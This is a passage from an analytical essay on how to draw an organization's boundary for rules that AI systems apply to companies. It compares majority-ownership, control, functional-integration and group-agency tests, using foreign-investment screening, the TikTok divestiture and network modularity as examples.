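Every version of the ownership test puts Elm in Alder's group, although Elm runs itself. The test's defenders can reply that Elm stays independent only as long as Alder wants it to, since Alder can replace Elm's directors. That is a good reason for caution if the worry is that Elm might pass goods to Alder, but a weaker one if Elm makes garden furniture and has only ever sent Alder dividends.

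Under the Affiliates Rule, a company like Elm can ask the Bureau to exclude it by amending Alder's entry, on the ground that it poses no significant risk of diverting goods to Alder. The committee that decides can add a company to the list by majority vote, but it must be unanimous to modify an entry. The Bureau expected about 35 such requests a year. The trade council wanted a general exemption for affiliates that do not share in the listed company's conduct and show no other sign of risk. This would be fairer to Elm, but somebody would have to examine what each affiliate does, which counting shares was supposed to make unnecessary.

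Elm's case is more serious for protective constraints because the test would treat an intrusion into Elm by Birch's agent as an internal matter. The investors who hold the other 40% of Birch have no stake in Elm through Birch and may not want the two companies' customer records mixed. Common ownership means Alder could settle a dispute between Birch and Elm, but it doesn't give Birch permission to enter Elm. A developer who uses this test to protect organizations therefore needs a separate rule about consent.

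A majority-ownership test can also miss companies that an owner still controls with a stake just under 50%. If Alder sold 10.1% of Birch, it would keep 49.9%, and Birch would leave the group. Cedar would leave too, because Birch was its only link to Alder. If the buyers were small investors who rarely vote together, Alder would lose little influence. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that a company covered only through its owners can escape the rule by changing them, while a company on the list stays restricted until officials remove it.

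Lowering the threshold would still leave owners an incentive to stay just below it. The Bureau asked for comments on a figure below 50 percent, and the trade council opposed it. A 25 percent threshold would cover Dogwood, but the next careful owner would stop at 24.9 percent. At that threshold, one company could also belong to four groups at once, including groups whose parents cannot make it do anything.

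The Bureau kept the 50% threshold and added a warning for companies below it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that the rule does not cover a company that a listed firm controls without owning half. However, a significant minority stake, or another tie such as shared directors, is a "Red Flag" that the exporter must investigate further. The Treasury likewise urges caution about companies that blocked persons may control without owning half. Alder's 30% stake in Dogwood and its choice of Dogwood's chief executive would almost certainly count as a Red Flag. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that "significant minority ownership" has no objective definition, and asked the Bureau to borrow criteria such as board seats and proxy votes from the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States.

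## Control without a majority: lessons from foreign investment screening

Alder's 30% stake in Dogwood is too small for a majority-ownership test, but a control test counts Dogwood as part of Alder's organization because Alder chooses its chief executive. The case for a control test is that many constraints on dealing with a company are about what the company can get others to do. If a supplier refuses to sell to Alder because Alder might pass chips to an army, selling to Dogwood carries much the same risk, since Dogwood's chief executive would find it hard to turn down the shareholder who chose her. A control test also means that selling a few Birch shares does little to help Alder, because Birch stays in the group, even at 49.9%, for as long as Alder can still control its decisions.

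Officials who screen foreign investment have the most practice at recognizing control without a majority. They review purchases by foreigners that might threaten national security. A foreign buyer who wants a chip maker's designs may need far less than half of its shares, so these officials have had to work out how owners with small stakes get what they want from a company.

### The American definition

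The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. The regulation, eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not anyone uses it. The power can come from a majority or "dominant minority" of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together. Important matters include selling the main assets, closing plants, approving the budget, ending significant contracts and appointing or dismissing senior managers.

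The regulation's worked examples show how little the size of a stake settles:

| Foreign investor's stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats, plus standard protections for minority shareholders | No |
| 20% | Two standard protections, and an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |

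The regulation lists six standard protections that do not by themselves give an investor control. They include the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution, and the power to stop the company from guaranteeing its majority owner's debts. They protect the value of a stake without letting the investor run the business. CFIUS considers any other protection case by case.

In another pair of examples, the shareholder records are identical. An American investor holds half of a company and five unrelated foreigners hold a tenth each. The five control the company if they vote as a block, even under an informal arrangement, but not if they have no arrangement.

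By the same reasoning, Birch's half of Cedar would normally give it control. The owner of the other half might have control too, because CFIUS accepts that several parties can control one business at once. In its partnership example, the general partner who runs a fund and two limited partners who can veto major investments all have control. So a control test, like a "50 percent or more" rule, can place Cedar in two organizations.

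If Alder were foreign and Dogwood American, Alder would very likely be found to control Dogwood because it chooses the chief executive. Elm would also count as controlled, even though it runs itself, because control includes power that is not used.

In 2018 Congress decided that control was too narrow a test and gave CFIUS authority over some investments that do not give the investor control. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put the change into effect. It covers non-controlling investments that give a foreign investor specified access to a business's information, rights in the business or involvement in its substantive decisions. A seat on the board is enough, as is a non-voting observer's seat. The change applies only to businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive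 personal data.

Suppose Alder owns 5% of a chip designer and has an observer on the designer's board. Alder can't direct the designer, and few people would call the two companies one organization, but the observer can learn what the designer is planning. A developer who wants to keep secrets from Alder therefore needs a rule about access as well as a definition of Alder's organization.

### Britain and the European Union

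Britain uses both percentage thresholds and a standard. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, an investor gains control when its shares or votes rise to more than 25%, to more than 50%, or to 75% or more. These thresholds follow British company law. An ordinary resolution, such as one to remove a director, passes with more than half of the votes cast. A special resolution, such as one to change the company's constitution, needs 75%, so anyone with more than 25% can block it.

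The Act also covers anyone who gains enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution, and anyone who becomes able "materially to influence the policy" of the company. HCR Law (2024) explains that the phrase means the same as in British merger control, and that the influence can come from veto rights. Shoosmiths' *The National Security and Investment Act 2021* lists other factors that officials consider, including rights to appoint directors, exclusive commercial rights, intellectual property and long-term contracts.

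Dogwood would fall under the Act as soon as Alder's stake passed 25%, whether or not Alder had influence over it. In certain sensitive sectors, an investor that crosses a percentage threshold must notify the government before completing the deal. An investor that gains only material influence doesn't have to, though the government can still call in the deal for review. That seems sensible, because it is fair to penalize investors for failing to notify only if they can tell when they must. One of the compulsory filings in American law also depends on a percentage. It applies to a "substantial interest", which eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets at 25% of the votes.

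In the European Union, each country screens investments itself, within a common framework. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires every member state to have a screening system, which the previous regulation, from 2019, only encouraged. The new regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but most of it applies only from January 17, 2028, and the 2019 regulation remains in use until then.

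The new regulation covers investments that give a foreigner "effective participation in the management or control" of a European company. An investor with decisive influence qualifies. According to the preamble, an investor may also qualify if it can materially affect the company's decisions through shares, votes, contracts, significant board representation or its leverage as a supplier. Purely financial holdings don't count. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) notes that the treatment of minority stakes is still unsettled and that the European Commission has promised guidelines on it.

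The reform also closes a gap created by judging buyers by where they were registered. Hungary had barred Xella, a Hungarian maker of building materials, from buying a quarry company because Xella's chain of owners led through Germany and Luxembourg to Bermuda. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the 2019 regulation did not cover the purchase, since Xella was an EU company. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) confirms that the new rules extend to EU-based investors ultimately controlled by someone outside the EU.

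Although the regulation is built around control, where a company is registered still matters in one respect. The regulation exempts reorganizations within a corporate group, except when they add a company from a non-EU country that was not already in the chain of owners. The drafters made this exception because that country's law might oblige the new company to hand over information to the country's intelligence services.

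### Dogwood's small shareholders

Minority control arises most simply when other shareholders don't vote. Suppose a motion at Dogwood needs more than half of the votes cast, and turnout is *t* as a share of all votes, including Alder's 30%. Alder's opponents can then cast at most *t* − 30%, so Alder wins whenever turnout is below 60%. To defeat Alder, the small investors must vote more than three-sevenths of their shares, about 43%, against it.

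Above 60% turnout Alder can lose, but it still has more influence than its 30% suggests. The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of this in 1954. Imagine that shareholders join the supporters of a motion one at a time, in random order. One of them is pivotal, meaning that the motion has a majority once that shareholder joins. The Shapley-Shubik index is the proportion of all possible orders in which a given shareholder is pivotal. With full turnout and a mass of tiny holders, the calculation for Alder is:

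1. Let *x* be the fraction of the small investors' shares that have joined before Alder. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. Those shares bring 0.7*x* of the votes. Alder is pivotal if that is not yet a majority but becomes one with Alder's 0.3.
3. This happens when 0.7*x* is between 0.2 and 0.5, so *x* is between 0.2/0.7 (29%) and 0.5/0.7 (71%).
4. The width of that range is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

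At lower turnout, the index is Alder's votes divided by all the other votes cast, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Turnout | Votes cast by others | Alder's index |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 43% |
| 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 45% | 67% |
| Below 60% | Below 30% | 100% |

The index also depends on how the remaining shares are divided. If one rival owned the other 70%, Alder's index would be zero. If two rivals owned 35% each, any two of the three could form a majority, so each would have an index of one-third. An ownership test would put Alder's stake at 30% in all these cases.

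An index of 43% is not the probability that Alder controls Dogwood. The calculation assumes that every level of agreement among the small investors is equally likely. If each of them instead voted by coin toss, they would split almost evenly and Alder would decide nearly every vote, but if they organized against Alder, it might lose every time. The index also leaves out Alder's power to pick the chief executive. It is useful evidence for a control test, but a fixed cutoff on the index would be about as arbitrary as one on shares.

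British regulators have considered shareholder turnout when assessing the influence of a minority stake. In 2006 the broadcaster BSkyB bought 17.9% of its rival ITV, enough to block a special resolution whenever turnout was below 71.6%. The Competition Commission concluded in 2007 that BSkyB would probably be able to block such resolutions and could materially influence ITV's policy. The government then required BSkyB to reduce its stake to below 7.5%.

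### Control through rights and contracts

Some shares also carry more votes than others. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with less than a fifth of its shares because most of his carry ten votes each. An investor may instead have a contractual right to appoint directors. An investor who appoints most of the board can normally control the company, but a single director on a board of seven can only read the board's papers and argue, not decide anything alone.

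A veto lets its holder stop decisions but not make them. Even so, Dogwood's chief executive has a strong reason to keep Alder happy if the board needs Alder's consent to dismiss her. An investor that can block the budget can also demand something else in return for approving it.

A golden share gives its holder, often a government, special powers that bear no relation to the share's value. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a golden share that requires the president's consent for steps such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring jobs abroad. An ownership test would not detect that influence because the government bought no ordinary shares.

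Lenders can restrict a company too. A loan agreement may forbid the borrower to sell assets or take on more debt without the bank's consent. While Dogwood pays on time, its bank has little say in how the company is run. If Dogwood is about to default, the bank may gain enough control to insist on a new chief executive, even though no shares have changed hands. CFIUS does not treat an ordinary loan from a foreign lender as control in itself, but it will consider the loan when an actual or likely default could put the lender in charge.

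Licences are harder to judge. If Dogwood's only product runs on Alder's software, and Alder can end the licence at a month's notice, Alder can probably get its way on many of Dogwood's other decisions. But nearly every company depends on someone else's software, and it would make no sense to count all of Microsoft's customers as part of Microsoft. Careful people could easily disagree about the two relevant facts, which are whether Dogwood could switch to another supplier and whether Alder uses the threat of ending the licence to influence decisions that have nothing to do with software.

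Contracts can even replace ownership altogether. China restricts foreign ownership in industries such as internet services, so many Chinese technology companies have raised money abroad through a variable interest entity, a company that somebody controls by contract without owning its shares. The usual arrangement works like this:

1. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own the operating company, which holds the Chinese licences.
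2. Foreign investors buy shares in a separate company, usually in the Cayman Islands, which owns a service company in China.
3. The operating company pays most of its profits to the service company as fees.
4. The founders give the service company the right to vote their shares, an option to buy them and a pledge over them as security.

The Cayman company owns none of the operating company, but contracts give it the votes and most of the profits. Accounting rules generally let it report the two as one business, while a majority-ownership test would treat them as separate. This control lasts only as long as the founders honour the contracts or a court enforces them. In 2011 Yahoo, then a large shareholder in Alibaba, disclosed that the payment service Alipay had left the Alibaba group. A company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, owned Alipay's shares, and Alibaba's management had ended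 the contracts that tied Alipay to the group.

### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold the American business. The law names ByteDance and TikTok, and also covers other large apps if a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, controls the company behind them. A company counts as controlled if it has its headquarters in such a country or was formed under its laws, if people or companies from there own at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction or control. The law therefore combines a named list with formal, ownership and control tests.

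An approved sale required more than a low shareholding. The president also had to determine that the sale ruled out any "operational relationship" between TikTok's American operations and ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm (the software that chooses which video a user sees next) and agreements to share data. This condition is a functional test because it concerns how the businesses work together.

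The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. In September 2025 he signed an order that accepted a proposed joint venture as a "qualified divestiture", the law's term for an adequate sale. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the deal closed on January 22, 2026.

TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, set out the venture's ownership in a memo reported by TechInformed. New investors hold 50%, including 15% each for the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi. Affiliates of some existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture has a seven-member board, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026).

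ByteDance is therefore a tenth of a percentage point below the threshold. Its stake and that of its investors' affiliates add up to exactly half, but the venture is not a ByteDance subsidiary under a 50 percent rule, because those investors own parts of ByteDance rather than the other way round.

Fortune (2026) points out that the venture largely follows Project Texas, a 2023 plan under which ByteDance would have stored American users' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. That plan did not satisfy American politicians, who then passed the 2024 law. The venture differs from Project Texas mainly in who owns the shares.

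The main dispute is about the algorithm. ByteDance licenses it to the venture, which is to retrain it on American users' data while Oracle oversees its security. In September 2025 the White House said that America would control the algorithm, while a Chinese internet regulator described the arrangement as a licence of Chinese intellectual property. Both descriptions could be accurate, since ByteDance can own the design while the venture runs its own copy. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned that relying on a ByteDance algorithm could allow continued Chinese control or influence. The venture also oversees only part of TikTok's American operations, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Strikes Deal to Keep TikTok Online in U.S* (2025). ByteDance's side kept advertising and e-commerce.

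Who controls the algorithm depends on who can change it, whether the venture needs updates from ByteDance, and whether ByteDance can end the licence. The companies have not published the full terms. If the venture can rewrite the software and keep it indefinitely, ByteDance's influence is probably modest. The ban on operational relationships is harder to reconcile with the deal, because a continuing licence looks a lot like the cooperation that Congress described. But Congress let the president decide whether the deal complied, and he decided that it did.

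An AI instructed to refuse ByteDance would serve the venture under a 20% ownership test, because ByteDance owns less than that. To apply a control test, the AI would need to read a contract it has never seen.

### Slow, secret and unpredictable?

Companies subject to control tests complain that nobody can predict the outcome of a case. The law firm Pillsbury says CFIUS's approach to control "eschews bright lines". Past decisions give little help, because CFIUS must by law keep confidential what the parties tell it, including the fact that they filed, and its public annual report is anonymized. The British government publishes summaries of the orders it makes, but Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* found no substantive commentary on individual decisions in the government's annual report. This is a serious handicap for an AI, which could study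 the regulation's eight examples but not the hundreds of cases that officials have decided since.

Figures on delay are easier to find. CFIUS assessed 347 transactions in 2025, of which 140 came in on a short form and 207 as full notices. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives the British figures for 2025–26, when the government received 1,324 notifications, called in 60 deals for a closer look and imposed conditions or a ban in nine. The average times were:

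| Type of case | Average time |
|---|---|
| US, short form | 30 days |
| US, full notice, closed in the first review | 45 days |
| US, full notice, closed after an investigation | 83 days |
| UK, called in and then cleared | 47 days after the call-in |
| UK, called in and given a final order | 97 days after the call-in |

These averages leave out some of the waiting. The American figures exclude days when the government was shut down for lack of funding. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and filed 51 of them again, which restarted the review period. In Britain, Mills & Reeve report that officials take 11 working days to accept a compulsory filing, up from seven. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* notes that requests for information, which pause the review period, have become more frequent.

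However, the figures cover the whole security review. Officials must also decide whether a deal is dangerous and what conditions would make it safe, which probably takes most of the time. Deciding only who has control should be quicker, especially if the parties hand over their shareholder agreements at the start.

The best reply to the complaint about unpredictability is that investors can ask first. Once CFIUS clears a deal, it generally cannot reopen the case unless someone misled it or broke the agreed conditions. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains that CFIUS's power to call in a deal it hasn't cleared never expires, so investors have good reason to file even when they don't have to. Most get an answer fairly quickly. CFIUS cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage, and Britain clears more than 95% of accepted filings without calling them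 in, always within 30 working days of accepting them.

An AI developer could offer something similar. Dogwood could submit its contracts and voting records, and every copy of the AI could then apply the developer's decision until Dogwood's circumstances changed. This would suit restrictive constraints, because Dogwood wants the service and so has a reason to submit its records. It would work much less well for protective constraints, because Elm does not know that Birch's agent is about to log in, and the agent can't wait 45 days for a decision.

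Advance clearance also depends on people being willing to ask for it, and a buyer hiding its control has little reason to ask. CFIUS identified thousands of potential deals in 2025 that nobody had reported to it. It looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. Many of the rest were surely harmless or outside its authority.

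## Functional integration: drawing the line from how the parts work together

Someone who secretly controls a company still has to send it instructions, and usually money and people as well. A functional test checks for these flows. It draws an organization's boundary where work, information and decisions stop being densely connected, so it groups Dogwood with Alder and leaves Elm out.

The case for the functional test is that the effects people worry about tend to spread between groups that work together. If Alder's and Dogwood's engineers draw parts from one storeroom, Alder can use chips sold to Dogwood the same afternoon, regardless of the size of Alder's stake. An agent that damages a database they share harms both. The test also covers the tenants' group that never registered, since its members plainly work together. It treats a shell company as part of whoever uses it, because the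 shell does no work of its own.

### Near-decomposability

The classic account is *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and organization theorist Herbert Simon. He calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. He imagines a perfectly insulated building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in hours, while the rooms take days to match each other. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through an aggregate, here their average temperature.

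By the same reasoning, we can test how integrated companies are by how fast trouble spreads between them. If the ordering system that Alder and Dogwood share fails on Monday morning, both stop work that morning, while Elm carries on. Elm does depend on Alder over several years, because Alder decides how much profit Elm may keep, but Alder sets this as a single total rather than through daily decisions.

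Simon also remarks that the formal hierarchy of a human organization exists "only on paper", and suggests charting who talks to whom and looking for dense clusters. The chart will show clusters at several levels, such as teams, departments and whole companies. Simon uses a cutoff to separate strong links from weak ones, and changing the cutoff changes the size of the parts. A functional test for an AI therefore also has to specify the level.

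### What an investigator would look for

Conversation is only one kind of link. An investigator who wanted to know whether Alder and Dogwood work as one business would look at several, and each has an innocent explanation to rule out:

| Link | Evidence of one organization | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The same people run both from day to day | An investor has one seat on the board |
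| Staff | Employees move between the two without new contracts | Both hire from one agency |
| Money | One pays the other's wages and bills | An ordinary loan |
| Computer systems | One login opens both companies' files | Both rent space from the same cloud provider |
| Premises | Mixed teams sit together | Both have the same landlord |
| Approvals | Dogwood's purchases need a signature at Alder | A bank or regulator must consent |

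American labor law already works roughly this way. The National Labor Relations Board can treat nominally separate companies as a single employer. No one factor decides the case, and the Board weighs how interrelated the companies' operations are, whether they have common management and ownership, and whether one office controls labor relations.

### Turning links into a score

Network scientists have a standard way to compare groupings, called modularity. It measures how far the links inside the groups exceed what chance would produce. Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, shows that the same formula works when links have weights, such as numbers of messages:

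```
Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij [ A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m ] δ(c_i, c_j)
```

- *i* and *j* run over all the companies, and the sum takes every pair in both orders, plus each company paired with itself.
- A_ij is the number of messages between *i* and *j*. For a company paired with itself, it is twice the number of internal messages, because both ends of each message are there.
- k_i is the number of message ends at company *i*.
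- *m* is the total number of messages, so there are 2*m* ends.
- k_i k_j / 2m is the number of messages that chance would put between *i* and *j* if every company kept its ends but the ends paired up at random.
- c_i is the group that contains *i*, and δ is 1 when both companies are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an investigator samples 1,000 messages from the Alder group. The counts are invented, and those on the diagonal are internal:

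| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 30 | 0 | 150 | 10 |
| Birch | | 150 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Cedar | | | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogwood | | | | 150 | 0 |
| Elm | | | | | 200 |
| **Message ends** | 390 | 440 | 300 | 460 | 410 |

Chance would put 390 × 460 / 2,000, or about 90, messages between Alder and Dogwood, and they exchange 150. Alder and Birch exchange 30, where chance would give 86. For a whole group, the formula reduces to the share of all messages that stay inside it, minus the square of its share of message ends. Alder and Dogwood together contribute 0.400 − 0.425² = 0.219. Adding up the groups gives:

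| Grouping | Messages inside groups | Expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, "50 percent or more": Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm together, Dogwood alone | 0.840 | 0.646 | 0.194 |
| Formal: five separate companies | 0.700 | 0.204 | 0.496 |
| Functional: Alder with Dogwood, Birch with Cedar, Elm alone | 0.950 | 0.360 | 0.590 |

The functional grouping scores highest of the 52 possible groupings, because Alder–Dogwood and Birch–Cedar are the only pairs that exchange more messages than chance predicts. Based on these numbers, Birch is not part of Alder's organization, even though Alder owns 60% of it.

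The score has no natural pass mark, though. Newman says that values of about 0.3 or more usually indicate a good division, and the formal grouping also meets that threshold. He also warns that heavy traffic doesn't always mean closeness. Many people fly between Los Angeles and Tokyo, for example, but they are separate cities. Similarly, a parts maker may write to its biggest customer constantly without being part of it. Message counts alone can't distinguish a close supplier from a department, so an investigator also needs the evidence about approvals and money.

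### Where the score breaks down

In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy identify a worse problem with modularity. Whether two clusters count as separate depends on the size of the whole network, including parts unrelated to either.

Merging two groups raises the score whenever they exchange more messages than chance predicts. Alder and Dogwood exchange 40 messages with Birch and Cedar, fewer than the 850 × 740 / 2,000 = 315 that chance predicts, so the two pairs stay apart. If the investigator adds messages between companies that never write to anyone in the Alder group, the total grows and the number expected by chance falls, even though the five companies behave as before. When the sample reaches 7,863 messages, the expected number drops below 40, and the highest-scoring grouping puts all four companies together. At about 32,600 messages, Elm joins them on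 the basis of ten messages.

Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of a ring of 30 clusters. Each has five members who are all linked to each other, and a single link joins each cluster to the next. The obvious division into 30 scores 0.876, but merging neighboring clusters into pairs scores 0.888. In general, a cluster may go undetected if it has fewer than √(*L*/2) internal links, where *L* is the number of links in the network. Here the limit is about 13, and each cluster has 10 internal links.

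*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) traces the fault to the model of chance, which assumes that any member could link to any other. In a large economy, that makes almost any contact look surprising. A drafter could avoid the drift by fixing in advance which companies to compare, but then the result would depend on who drew up the list. The scale may also depend on who is looking. *Identifying network communities with a high resolution* (2007) gives the example of the head of the United Nations, who may see each country as a community, while a schoolchild sees classes. It adds that one false link can make two small communities inseparable. The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) also describes modularity as extremely sensitive to individual connections. An AI that attributed a few emails to the wrong company might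 therefore treat two businesses as one.

Good and colleagues found a second failure, that many different groupings score almost as well as the best one. In a network of 20 equal clusters with few links between them, merging two clusters lowers the score by at most 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to combine the clusters along their links. The most drastic combinations score badly, but a great many score close to the best. The problem gets worse as the number of clusters rises, so the method works worst on the networks with the clearest parts. In three real metabolic networks (maps of the chemical reactions in a cell), high-scoring groupings differed even in what their largest groups contained. Two programs that both maximize modularity can therefore return different organizations from the same data, with little difference in score to favor either.

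Lawyers would recognize this as vagueness. A vague term such as "integrated business" has clear cases and borderline ones, and competent people who know all the facts still disagree about the borderline ones. The near-equal groupings are a numerical version of this disagreement. The resolution limit corresponds instead to the way a word like "tall" depends on context, since a building that is tall in a village isn't tall in Manhattan. Good and colleagues conclude that choosing among the groupings requires outside information, and they suggest combining many good groupings instead of trusting one. An AI could treat two companies as one organization only if nearly all the high-scoring groupings include them in the same group, and report other cases as undecided.

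### The Markov blanket of a company

Modularity depends on the number of messages, regardless of what they change. Critch instead uses Markov blankets, which are about prediction. Dogwood's blanket would consist of channels such as its orders, payments, deliveries and mail. If knowing Alder's plans helps predict Dogwood's next step even when we know what passed through those channels, some influence is bypassing them, perhaps through a phone call to the chief executive. With enough such influence, a line around both companies would fit better than a line around Dogwood alone.

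Shared systems are hard to fit into this picture. In the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Scott Garrabrant doubted that a boundary splits neatly into a part that acts and a part that perceives, because some of it may be controlled by both sides or by neither. A server that Alder and Dogwood run jointly is an example.

A deeper objection is that a Markov blanket may be a feature of a model rather than a real boundary. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a property of diagrams that show which variables depend on which. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers later used them to mark the real edges of cells, minds and even societies. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue that this confuses two ideas, which they call "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is part of a scientist's model. The scientist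 picks some variables, draws the diagram and reads off which of them shield the others. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues stress that the mathematics establishes only the first kind. Anyone who wants the second has to add philosophical premises, and the case for a real boundary rests mostly on those premises. A short commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), likewise places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

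This matters for companies because an investigator chooses what goes in the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the chief executive's private phone, Dogwood may look well shielded from Alder. If each node is a department, the blanket may surround the sales team. A defender can reasonably reply that nobody should expect a single true boundary and that an AI needs only a useful map. But two AIs will draw the same line only if somebody tells both of them which variables to use, and Alder's lawyers would then argue about that choice.

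### Boundaries that move

Companies also hire people, change offices and switch data centers. This kind of movement seemed to defeat the idea in Abram Demski's 2023 post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, which credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. A blanket is a fixed set of nodes in a diagram of the world. Suppose each node is a small region of space at one moment. You can draw a blanket around something that sits still or moves on a known path. But an agent goes to different places depending on what happens to it, so no fixed set of nodes will contain all of the agent and nothing else. You could use a diagram with a node that represents the agent wherever it goes, but you would have to identify the agent before you could draw the blanket.

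John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a blanket need not be a set of nodes and can be any quantity that, once known, makes the inside and the outside independent. One example is the temperature of a person's skin, which remains well defined when the person walks across the room. Demski accepted this and added a note that his argument had wrongly assumed that the blanket must fit into a diagram of causes. But Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of this idea still lacks an account of where the agent is, and Demski pointed out that without the diagram, it is hard to recover the distinction between inputs and outputs that Critch's definition needs.

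For Dogwood, the counterpart of skin temperature would be something like "whatever passes through Dogwood's current mail server and loading dock". That description still works after a move, but an AI can use it only if someone keeps a list of Dogwood's current servers and docks. In practice, the functional test would rely on company records for that list, such as the payroll and the hosting contracts.

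### Measuring how far a company predicts itself

None of this explains how to find a boundary when nobody has proposed one. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, offer measures that an investigator could calculate for any proposed division. They treat an individual as something that carries information about itself from the past into the future. They allow for degrees of individuality, for individuals inside other individuals, and for individuals at the level of societies. Let S be the state of the candidate, E the state of everything else, and a prime the next moment:

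```
A* = I(S′ ; S)         how well the candidate's present predicts its future
A  = I(S′ ; S | E)     what its present adds if you already know E
nC = I(S′ ; E | S)     what E adds if you already know its present
```

The last quantity closely resembles Critch's infiltration. In a toy example of how the measures behave, Alder tosses a coin each month to decide whether to hold a sale. Dogwood does whatever Alder did the month before. Elm tossed a coin once, long ago, and has repeated that decision ever since. One coin toss carries one bit of information.

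| Candidate | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogwood | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alder and Dogwood | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alder, Dogwood and Elm | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first three rows show the results a functional test should give. Elm predicts itself, while Dogwood can be predicted only together with Alder. But adding Elm to the pair raises both A* and A to two bits, although Elm is unrelated to the other two. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that these two measures never fall as the candidate grows, so the measures can't locate a precise edge without a penalty for size. The size of that penalty would determine how large an organization the test identifies, much as Simon's cutoff does.

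The search is also enormous. According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, *n* variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 divisions into system and environment. That is 30 for the five Alder companies, but about 10³⁰¹ if the variables are a thousand employees. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to groups of species, counting a group as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse. This criterion shows when to stop searching, but applying it requires a long run of measurements. Ecologists can count populations over time, but outsiders rarely have a comparable record of what happens inside a company.

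Even a perfect record of how the parts behave might not be enough to draw the line. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) studies cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, and proves that two systems can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. Two exact copies of a pattern look the same in every record, but disturbing one need not affect the other. Similarly, if two shops use the same price list and software and their records match week after week, one manager might run both, or both might follow the same supplier's advice. Closing one shop for a day and watching the other would help to tell which.

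An AI ordered to keep out of Elm's systems can't run that experiment, because the orders forbid disturbing Elm. It would have to look for past disturbances, such as a strike, a power cut or a failed software update. If Dogwood's deliveries stopped on the day Alder's warehouse flooded but Elm's deliveries continued, that is better evidence about who works with whom than a year of message counts.

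## Group agency: an organization is whatever decides as one

A flood at Alder's warehouse would also stop the deliveries of an independent trucking firm whose only customer is Alder. Companies can depend on each other completely and still decide separately. Philosophers who study group agency therefore look at decisions instead of interactions. On their view, some collectives form their own beliefs and goals and act on them. Such a collective is a group agent, and it extends only as far as its decision-making.

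This test is appealing because many instructions about organizations assume a decision-maker. Only something that can decide can give an AI permission, break a promise or deserve a penalty. The test also works well when an organization changes. Elm can replace its staff, offices and servers and remain the same organization as long as its decision-making is continuous. An unregistered tenants' group can also pass if it holds meetings and sticks to the decisions made there.

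### Decisions that belong to the company

The American philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can act intentionally because it has an internal decision structure. This consists of an organization chart, which sets out the posts and who answers to whom, and rules, usually part of company policy, for recognizing a decision as the company's own. Suppose Birch's policy lets managers spend up to $10,000 on keeping its records accurate. A manager who hires an AI agent to remove duplicate records is deciding for Birch. If he hires it to read a rival's mail out of a private grudge, the decision is his own, even though Birch paid.

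On French's account, Elm would be separate if its own board made the final decisions about it. If Elm's larger purchases needed a signature from someone at Alder, Alder's decision structure would extend into Elm for those purchases.

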